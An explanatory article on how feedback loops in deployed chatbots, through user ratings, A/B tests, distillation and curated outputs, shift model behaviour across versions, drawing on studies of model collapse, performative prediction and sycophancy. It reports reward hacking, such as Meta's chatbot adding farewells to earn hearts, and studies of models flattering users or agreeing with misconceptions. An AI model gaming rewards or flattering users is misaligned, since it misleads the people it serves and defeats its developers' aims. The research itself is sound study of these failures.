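# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems: how user feedback, A/B tests and distillation change model behaviour

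## What is a feedback loop in a deployed AI system?

A feedback loop in a deployed AI system is a cycle in which a model's behaviour affects the data or decisions that shape its next version. The most familiar example is a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. The chatbot's developer changes that model often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch. Between updates, people's use of the model produces ratings, return visits and transcripts. The model's behaviour affects this data, so it also influences the next version if the developer uses the data to build it. One round of this cycle, from a deployed model to the successor trained on its data, is called a generation.

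These loops can produce drift, an unintended change in a model's behaviour across versions. Researchers look for drift by tracking traits, which are measurable behavioural tendencies. Examples include verbal habits and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

### One turn of the cycle

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, lets users attach a heart to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used those hearts to train the chatbot's model. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team assembled a million exchanges in which a tenth of the answers had hearts, and trained a small model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one. They used that estimate as a reward signal, which is a score that training pushes the chatbot's model to raise. They trained three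 versions of the chatbot's model on scores for helpfulness and safety, plus the heart score with a weight of zero, 0.1 or 0.3, and gave each version to randomly chosen users.

The version with the largest weight drew hearts 28% more often than the version with none. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, compared with 0.72% for the version with none. In some chats it ended turn after turn with a farewell, although the user had typed only gibberish. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, and messages containing "bye" in the training data had received hearts at twice the average rate, so the model trained to predict hearts learned to associate them with farewells. The extra farewells are an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

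The loop closes when hearts given to the new version, which says "bye" about four times as often, become training data for the next version. Han and colleagues ran the cycle only once, so their results can't show whether the habit would grow further or users would tire of it and stop rewarding it.

### How a developer updates a chatbot

OpenAI starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. It then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example responses, which OpenAI describes as "written by humans or existing models". Earlier models can therefore influence a new one from this step on.

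In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI's reward signals assess whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, because adding a new signal reduces the influence of the existing ones even if nobody changes those signals.

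Some developers also use preference optimisation, usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of responses labelled to show which one is preferred. OpenAI doesn't describe such a step, but Meta does. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version went through SFT, then DPO, then RL, and Meta used the DPO step to make small, urgent fixes to safety and style.

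Meta's RL step draws on preference pairs too, by way of a reward model, a separate model whose output is the reward signal. For a conversation x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the reward model r learns by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wider margin. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has ever compared.

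OpenAI then tests a candidate model offline, on stored prompts and without users, in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also runs safety evaluations, which can block a launch, and has in-house experts talk to the model at length to judge how it feels in use. If the candidate still looks like an improvement, the company runs an A/B test before release, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

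### Three routes from deployment to the next version

User ratings can become part of the reward used to train a model. Meta used heart reactions this way, and OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update that it released and withdrew within days in April 2025. User feedback has continued to guide updates since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, as one that "directly reflects user feedback", though feedback can guide an update without entering a reward signal. Raw user signals are noisy. Nie and colleagues tried several, including love reactions and written comments, and kept only the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. Their main reward came from trained annotators who ranked pairs of responses, but many of the conversations they judged came from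 live traffic, so the deployed model still influenced what they saw.

*Developers use usage metrics to choose which candidate model to deploy.* User behaviour affects the choice between finished models but doesn't directly change any of them. Meta typically gave each arm of its A/B tests 10% of traffic for seven days and compared engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and engagement depth, the amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised both. Choosing a model selects all of its behaviour, including traits that no reward signal scored. If one candidate flatters users more and flattered users return more often, choosing on engagement favours flattery, regardless of what the training aimed at.

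Developers can also use old ratings to screen a candidate model before any users try it. Han and colleagues compared their heart score with the actual rate of hearts for ten past versions of the model and found a correlation of 0.95. They proposed using the score to hold back weak candidates, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

*Model outputs become training data.* For each prompt from user traffic, Meta had a model write several answers, scored them with a reward model, and added the best one to the SFT data if it passed a threshold. Some answers came from models with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the deployed model had 70 billion. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs in this way is called distillation. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model given extra context, such as instructions the student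 does not see. Meta rebuilt the data set at every update to keep it close to on-policy data, meaning data produced by the model version being trained.

Model outputs can return as training data without anyone planning it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, point to the growing amount of model-written text on the internet, where developers collect pre-training data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the reuse of outputs is also one way a rewarded verbal habit can spread.

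A deployed model's unwanted behaviour can also shape its successor by prompting the developer to correct it. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which showed unwanted behaviour during limited internal use that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

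### Change within a single conversation

A model can also behave differently at the end of a long chat than at the start, with no training in between. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ContextEcho*, using real sessions with coding assistants. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and compared its answer with the same model's answer after meaningless filler of equal length. For example, a model would say it had no favourite programming language after the filler but name Python after hours of debugging. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how well they kept to an assistant's manner. Inserting a single exchange restored that manner in nearly all the models they measured.

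*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a related effect in simulated chats of up to 15 turns, with a second AI playing the user. Three models' internal activity moved away from its usual assistant pattern in therapy-like and philosophical conversations but stayed near it in coding and writing conversations.

Both works call the effect "persona drift". Unlike drift across versions, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and a new chat starts from the original behaviour. A session becomes part of a feedback loop only if its ratings or transcript later help train or select a successor model.

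### Amplification, maintenance, decay and erosion

Across generations a trait can grow stronger (amplification), stay roughly level (maintenance) or grow weaker (decay). Roe and colleagues gave amplification a numerical test. They plant a trait in a first model, the seed, and train each later model on data from the one before. Another language model rates how strongly the responses show the trait, from 1 to 100. If s(M) is the score of model M, the change after j cycles is

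Δ_j = s(M_j) − s(M_seed),

and a run counts as amplification if Δ_j reaches 15 points or more at the fourth cycle or later. The threshold keeps ordinary variation in the ratings from passing as growth, at the price of ignoring any rise that stays below 15 points. By this standard Meta's farewells do not yet qualify, since they cover one generation only.

The seed model is the fixed reference here, meaning a model, data set or test that stays the same across versions. Comparing each model only with its predecessor could miss slow growth, because a gain of four points per cycle looks like noise each time but adds up to 20 points after five cycles.

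How a trait develops depends partly on feedback strength, which is how much of a model's current behaviour becomes part of the target its successor learns. In the basic SFT experiments by Roe and colleagues, feedback strength is high because the successor learns only from its predecessor's outputs. Meta mixes recent outputs with safety data and with older training data from Llama 3.1, its starting model. This should lower feedback strength.

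Erosion is the weakening of a behaviour the developer wanted, unlike the decay of a fault, which is welcome. It can happen even when every instruction favouring that behaviour stays in place. In the experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety unchanged, yet the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller heart weight and by 16% with the larger one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Refusals were at risk too, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal even when it is right, and valid refusals sometimes received lower heart scores. The team relied on the separate safety reward to offset this, but the safety score still fell somewhat.

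### Two cases from before chatbots

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products that a person sees, raised the same problem earlier. A click strengthens both the user's interest in an item and the system's estimate of that interest, so the system shows the item again. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated one user and 100 items, five of which were shown at each step. Under four of the five selection methods tested, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. Random selection avoided that narrowing, although interests still moved slowly towards extremes. The simulation assumed that clicks change tastes, so it shows what happens if people respond that way.

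Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Police record crime where they patrol, so the software sends them back to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the model draws a ball at random and sends an officer to the area of that colour. It then puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other, in the long run the model sends every patrol to the second area, even though the rates differ by only one percentage point. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, and the system never detects that the rates are equal.

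The urn model goes wrong because it receives no crime records from areas without a patrol, much as users can rate only the answers a chatbot gives. When Ensign and colleagues added crimes reported by residents, which are recorded regardless of where the officer is, the runaway effect weakened but did not disappear.

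## When does a loop amplify a behaviour, and when does it settle?

In the policing model, a difference of one percentage point between two areas was enough to draw every patrol to one of them. Other feedback loops level off long before they reach an extreme. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a mathematical framework that covers both cases. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when drivers follow a traffic forecast to a clear road and jam it.

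Developers usually respond to such effects by retraining. They fit a new model to the data from the last deployment, deploy it, and repeat. A stable point of this process is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because that model already fits the data from its own deployment at least as well as any other model would.

Some loops have no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. They prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if

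ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ measures how steeply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Roughly, the data must shift little relative to how strongly they determine the best model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) found ways to reach stable points for some losses with weaker curvature. The 2020 proof still requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have.

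A stable model isn't necessarily the best one to deploy. Suppose a coin comes up heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, at which the coin comes up heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time, because a higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that the gap between a stable model and the best one can be large.

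### A recursion for strong feedback

The condition above covers models with a weak influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong influence, using the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. The average watch time then has two parts:

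average outcome = a × s + b × f_t.

The stable signal s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and a is its strength. The current model's prediction is f_t, and b is the feedback strength.

The next model chooses the prediction v that minimises its squared error plus a penalty d on large predictions. Leaving out noise that v can't affect, it minimises

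(v − (a × s + b × f_t))² + d × v².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + d) × v = a × s + b × f_t, so

f_{t+1} = (a/(1 + d)) × s + (b/(1 + d)) × f_t.

The prediction stays the same from one round to the next only if it equals a × s/(1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by b/(1 + d). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. Otherwise, it converges only if it starts at that value. The table shows four cases with s = 1, a = 0.2 and a starting prediction of 0.

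| b | d | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.542 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.662 | 3.19 | grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.231 | 0.303 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

Without feedback, the prediction would settle at 0.2. With feedback of 0.9, it settles at 2.0, so a loop can amplify a signal tenfold and still settle. It does so slowly, covering only about two thirds of the distance to 2.0 in ten rounds. Negative feedback, as in the traffic example, makes the value swing above and below its final level, which is lower than it would be without feedback.

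The first two rows look alike in the early rounds, but the first levels off and the second never does. Hardt shows how to use three consecutive models to tell them apart. The change from round 2 to round 3, divided by the change from round 1 to round 2, equals b/(1 + d). This is 0.162/0.18 = 0.9 in the first row and 0.242/0.22 = 1.1 in the second. The method needs accurate measurements and a loop that stays the same between rounds. If a developer changes the training data or reward weights with each update, the ratio will reflect those changes as well as the feedback.

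A penalty on large values usually helps a model trained on limited data handle new cases. In Hardt's recursion, it restrains the feedback, and a large enough penalty can stabilise positive feedback of any strength. It also shrinks the prediction, so the final value of 0.5 in the third row doesn't measure the size of the signal. Hardt claims that retraining recovers the *direction* of the stable signal, meaning how the videos rank relative to each other. For a ranking system, where only the order matters, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round achieves the same thing without a penalty.

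Feedback can even put items in the wrong order if it is stronger for some than for others. Suppose video A has a stable signal of 1 and feedback of 0.9, while the better video B has a signal of 2 and feedback of 0.5. With a = 0.2 and no penalty, A settles at 2.0 and B at 0.8, so the worse video ranks first. A penalty of 0.5 brings A to 0.33 and B to 0.4, which restores the correct order. Hardt's formulas still guarantee convergence when feedback is unequal, but the scores no longer converge to a uniformly scaled copy of the stable signal.

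### What retraining converges towards

Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and concludes that repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. The mathematics holds for any stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, so this is reassuring only if that signal is quality.

A lasting human preference for flattery would count as a stable signal. If people reward flattering answers whatever model they are using, that preference is present in every round of data, and retraining converges towards it just as it would towards accuracy. Users' habit of giving hearts to farewells at Meta may be similarly lasting. If users like both accuracy and flattery, the stable signal is a mixture of the two, and repeated retraining does not separate them. The developer's intention affects the result only if something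 in the training target carries it from round to round, such as labels from trained annotators or a reward for following a written specification.

Applying the recursion to a chatbot also takes an extra assumption, because Hardt models a predictor, whereas flattery is a tendency in what a model writes. The numbers in the table could represent a rate of flattery only if the target for the next model also splits into a part that users would reward anyway and a part that reflects the current model's habits. Hardt extends the proof to some nonlinear responses and to feedback that varies over time. If feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty, the starting model's influence still fades with retraining, but later models may end up following a signal that keeps changing. The theorem assumes exact fits to unlimited data, and Hardt doesn't test it on a deployed system.

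### Training on model-written text

Language models fit the same pattern when part of their training text comes from earlier models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. With unlimited text and a perfect fit, a successor reproduces the proportions in its training data. If a fraction λ of each round's data comes from the current model and the rest from a real source that never changes, Hardt's recursion becomes

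error_{t+1} = λ × error_t,

where the error is the gap between the model's probability for a token and the real one.

Suppose real text uses a certain phrase in 5% of the places where it would fit, and the first model uses it in 15%, an error of 10 percentage points. If 20% of each round's data is real, λ is 0.8 and the error falls to 8 points after one round, 6.4 after two and about 1.1 after ten. If none of the data is real, the error stays at 10 points, because each model copies the previous one exactly. In this idealised setting, a model trained only on its own output maintains a habit without amplifying it.

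Many developers keep old data and add to it, which slows the correction because text containing the original error stays in the pool. Suppose the first model learned its error from a pool the same size as one round of new data, and each later round adds a batch that is 20% real. By Hardt's formula, the error is still about 6.6 points after ten rounds, and it keeps falling more and more slowly.

These results depend on perfect copying and on a real source that doesn't change. On the public internet, the source probably does change, since people increasingly write with the help of models. Copying is also imperfect in practice, and research on model collapse examines the effects.

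### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which model output contaminates the training data of later generations. Early on, models lose information about rare events. Later, they converge on a narrow range of output that hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that every data set is finite. If a rare word doesn't appear in one generation's output, the next model has no examples of it. Imperfect training and the limited range of patterns a model can represent add further errors.

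The team tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens, trained the model on them, and had it predict the 64 tokens after each block. Those predictions formed a new data set of the same size, which they used to train the next generation of the model. They measured performance by perplexity on the original test text (lower is better). Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations when they kept none of the original data, but the models lost only a little performance when they included a random 10% of it each time.

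Averages don't show how strange some of the output became. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant remarks on architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected that repetitive text was the cause, but penalising repetition during generation made later models worse.

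The rarer material is, the sooner it tends to disappear. A word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000 tokens, but almost no chance of being absent from a batch of a million. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that the number of generations before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original text. Common habits of phrasing, which users notice most, are therefore the least likely to disappear in this way.

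Shumailov and colleagues' harshest test discarded the original data after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new set of equal size. They trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the new and old stories together. Models trained only on new stories got steadily worse at predicting text like the original, while those trained on all the stories stayed as good as before or improved. Because the models that kept the old stories also had more training data, the team ran a control in which the set of new stories grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

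They also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each data set replaces the last, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If data accumulate, the multiplier is

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds the multipliers are 10 and 1.55. New noise matters less and less under accumulation because the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data.

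Accumulation worked less well for image models called variational autoencoders. When these were trained on photographs of faces, error still rose, although much more slowly than under replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. For language models, later work has mostly supported the reply. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites numerous studies in which adding to the original data kept error bounded, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses that attribute severe collapse to strong assumptions.

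GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' main language experiment, so a fixed reference protected the later models, regardless of who wrote it. The same protection would preserve any unwanted habit in the original data. Keeping old data therefore looks helpful in their experiments, which start from a sound data set, and slow in Hardt's example, which starts from a faulty one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also average their measure over whole stories, so a model could pick up a verbal habit with little effect on the result.

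### Why some biases grow

Chance removes rare words, but it doesn't consistently make a common trait more common. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, identify a mechanism that does. If two thirds of the people in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing visible distinguishes them, a model that always picks the most likely label will call everyone a nurse. If its labels become training data, the share of people labelled as nurses rises. A model that picks labels at random in the learned proportions will call about two thirds of them nurses, so the share stays about the same.

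In their general model, each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. If training and prediction together shift a bias by at most δ relative to the training data, and this error doesn't grow as the data set does, the total shift can never exceed

((m + k)/m) × δ.

If the model labels 80% of new examples, the multiplier is 5, so an error of one point at each step can build up to at most five points. The multiplier falls to 2 if people label half of the examples. How far an error can build up depends as much on its size at each step as on the share of human data.

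Two image experiments measured this amplification when the model labelled 80% or 50% of the new training data. In the first, half of the pictures in the training set were of dogs, and the classifier had little tendency to exaggerate that share. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labels and 0.3 points with 50%. The second experiment covered activities such as cooking, for which 60% to 80% of the people in the data had the label "female". The average across these activities was about 70%, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. Within 16 rounds, this rose to 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. Using human labels for half of the new data made little difference in the second experiment because most of the exaggeration was already present in the first model.

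The researchers then had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of the new data in each round. They compared two ways of choosing words. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the likelier words, while beam search looks for the most probable sentence overall. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The beam-search result exceeded the theoretical limit. The researchers' explanation is that a language model isn't guaranteed to keep δ small with beam search.

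A feedback loop can also amplify a decrease. Toxic sentences made up 23% of the original data but only 14.5% of the first beam-search model's output, and the share fell to 11.5% by the end. Feedback increased the model's initial departure from the data, which in this case was towards less toxic output.

Shumailov and colleagues also generated their text with beam search, which may have caused some of the degradation they saw. Taori and Hashimoto found one remedy that kept beam search. They trained the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data and its output behaved more like a random sample. This reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but it raised perplexity on new text from 32 to 599, so the remedy is a poor choice for a general-purpose model.

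### When people choose which outputs survive

In practice, people often choose which model outputs return to the training data. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the public data set JourneyDB includes only those that users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on such choices has much the same effect as training on an explicit reward.

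They assume that each output x has an appeal r(x) to users, and that the chance of a user picking it from a group is proportional to e^{r(x)}. If users choose from a very large group, one round of training changes the probability of x from p_t(x) to

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^{r(x)} / (average of e^{r} over the model's outputs).

After t rounds, the probability of x is its original probability multiplied by e^{t × r(x)} and rescaled. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives the same formula when it maximises r with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the first model. Each round of curation therefore has the same effect as weakening this penalty, even though nobody has specified a reward or changed a setting.

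Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering and users are twice as likely to pick a flattering answer as a plain one. The formula gives a flattering share of 18% after one round, 78% after five and 99% after ten. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process ends with all outputs at the highest level of appeal the first model could reach. Change is fastest while outputs differ widely in appeal, and it stops when they no longer differ. Choosing from smaller groups slows the process.

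When users choose which outputs enter the training data, mixing in real data no longer returns the model to the original proportions. If 20% of each round's data is real, 10% of that real data is flattering, and the other 80% is outputs users chose, the share of flattering outputs settles at about 65%. If half of the data is real, it settles at 25%. A 20% share of real data removed nearly all of an error when outputs returned unfiltered, but here it only stops flattery from taking over completely. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from its reference data. When users choose among four candidates, that guarantee applies only if curated outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data.

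The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and dogs. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user preferred planes, the model produced almost only planes within ten rounds. In a second run, the user preferred the pictures an image classifier labelled most confidently. This rule didn't explicitly favour any class, but the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real pictures made up two thirds of the data, the mix stayed roughly even while the average appeal still rose.

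Real data protects a model less if some of the people choosing among its outputs want to steer it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model from choices designed to mislead it.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) combines random loss and deliberate choice in one theory. Drift, as in genetics, is a change in frequency due to chance alone. On average, a rare phrase keeps the same frequency from one round to the next, but if it reaches zero it can't return. Selection depends on what people and automated filters publish. The theory uses n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, because their long-run behaviour can be calculated exactly.

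If publication passes on whatever the models typically produce, the text loses its longer-range structure until a model with a short memory can reproduce all of it. If text is selected for publication based on something beyond what is typical, such as correctness or novelty, that structure can last indefinitely. Riis confirmed both outcomes in a simulation of 40 generations. In a separate run on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, favouring phrases that the model could continue for longer made the text more repetitive. Filtering can also discard failed attempts that a later model might have learned from, such as failed attempts to debug a program.

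Riis doesn't claim that modern language models obey these equations, and experiments would have to show whether particular traits grow over generations in such models. The theory does explain why a loop's effect depends on its subject matter. A program passes or fails its tests whichever model wrote it, so selection can keep favouring correctness. Open-ended prose has no comparable test, so filtering it may simply reinforce people's existing social and editorial preferences.

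## What does a model learn from being trained on user ratings?

Midjourney's users pick the best of four pictures, but chatbot users usually rate one answer at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer enough to click the button. Developers who train on thumbs-up data treat it as evidence that the answer was good, but users often like answers that aren't good.

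### What a thumbs-up misses

Few users leave ratings, as with the hearts at Meta, and those who do may not resemble those who don't. If nine in ten users are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to leave a rating, only 47% of the ratings will be positive. A developer can still use ratings to compare two versions, as long as people's rating habits stay the same. Training on the ratings is riskier, because it fits the model to the minority who rate.

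Users also tend to rate an answer before they know how it turned out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that people may approve of an answer whose harm appears only later. They add that users can't see everything an assistant does. If a chatbot tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error, the user sees only what the chatbot writes about it. A few users may also reward harmful answers on purpose.

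A thumbs-up doesn't compare answers either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so the data can't show which answer led to the rating, or how the user would have rated a different one.

### How a reward changes a model's answers

When developers use RL to raise a model's predicted ratings, they usually add a penalty that keeps the new model close to a reference model, typically the model as it stood before RL. For a given prompt, let p_old(x) be the probability that the reference model writes answer x, and r(x) the reward for that answer. Training looks for the new probabilities that maximise

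average of r(x) − t × average of log(p_new(x)/p_old(x)),

where both averages run over the new model's answers. The second average, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. Here t is the weight of the penalty, whereas in Ferbach and colleagues' formula it counted rounds. The best solution is

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × e^{r(x)/t} / Z,

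where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The simplest case has only two kinds of answer, agreeable and plain. Let q₀ be the old share of agreeable answers, q the new share, and B the extra reward that agreeable answers earn. Training then maximises

B × q − t × [q × log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^{B/t}.

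Training therefore multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^{B/t}. If 10% of answers start out agreeable, the odds are 1 to 9. A bonus B equal to t multiplies those odds by e (about 2.72), which raises the share of agreeable answers to 23%. If the developer halves the penalty weight t, the share rises to 45% instead. A second round that used the new model as its reference would start from the higher share.

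The same bonus has less effect on a rare behaviour. With a bonus equal to t, agreeable answers that start at 1% reach only 2.7%, while those that start at 50% reach 73%. A behaviour the reference model never shows stays at zero, because the bonus multiplies its starting probability. Adding one point to every answer's reward changes nothing, because only differences in reward matter.

### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

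The calculation assumed that agreeable answers earn a bonus. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a bonus in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and people also favoured truthful answers.

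The team then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared convincing answers that agreed with them against answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts and gave the crowd-workers no internet access.

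Those crowd-workers had no personal stake in the misconceptions, but chatbot users often have a stake in what they ask about, particularly when they want advice about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on such advice with 1,604 people. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the same title and adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

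In the most realistic of the three, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that affirmed what they had done or one that didn't. People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (about 9%). They also trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it, by 0.61 points (13%). But they were more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.03 points, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points.

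In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a conflict where a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. They too rated affirming replies higher. In the added experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

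Training on these ratings would reward advice that left people less willing to repair a relationship. However, the experiments may overstate the preference for flattery. They compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference could come from a dislike of criticism. All the participants lived in the United States, and the experiments recorded whether they said they would return, not whether they did.

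Everyday comparisons between answers show a weaker preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human choices and had a language model grade how strongly each answer validated the user. They also recorded whether validation was warranted, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people preferred the more validating answer to the less validating one.

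| Data set | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Low-stakes claims | High-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

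In all three sets, ties were the most common result. Much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user's claim was valid, which weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery. However, Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ratings inside a product, and its users favoured validation most strongly on invalid claims about morality or relationships, where the table suggests validation does the most harm. The three sets also differ in the questions people asked, so who the raters were may not explain the whole difference.

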